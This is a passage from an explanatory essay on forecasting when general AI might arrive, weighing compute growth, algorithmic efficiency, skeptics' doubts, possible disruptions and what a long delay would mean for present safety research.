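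The width of the range matters as much as the growth rate. Dung's judgement that GPT-4 was already close to human-level reasoning supports a narrow range, while a reader persuaded by Dreyfus or by Allen and Greaves would choose a wider one. Giving every power of ten an equal chance assumes that the next tenfold increase is as likely to be enough as the fifteenth, so it is not a neutral choice.

Better algorithms have the same effect in the calculation as extra compute, so they can raise the probability even in the most pessimistic scenario, where compute stops growing in 2035. If algorithms keep improving by 9% a year, the probability for 2100 rises from 24% to 42%. If they improve threefold a year, effective compute covers the whole range by about 2050. Progress that fast on a fixed stock of chips is doubtful, since much of the past gain in efficiency seems to have depended on growing compute.

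The 100% entries are not credible, because they assume that some amount of compute within the range is certain to be enough. Marcus, Dreyfus and others deny this. The simplest way to allow for their doubts, shown in the last row, is to multiply every result by the chance that they are wrong. A reader who gives present methods a 20% chance of ever working would get 17% by 2100 from compute alone, and would then need to add the chance that someone discovers a better method.

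The calculation leaves out several other things that could delay general AI. Extra compute may bring less improvement if good training data runs short, and a model that is possible in principle may take years of experiments to build. Dung also concedes that a catastrophe such as nuclear war could stop technological progress. He tells readers either to lower their confidence in his first premise or to read his argument as assuming no such disruption.

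A long delay would affect what people should do now, even if general AI remained likely to arrive. Thorstad points out that safety research on today's systems may be useless for a later kind of AI, just as methods for making older rule-based systems safe might not help with deep learning. Later generations might also know more and have more money for the problem. But in the first scenario nearly one-fifth of the probability falls before the end of 2030, so someone who accepted its assumptions could not count on having that time.
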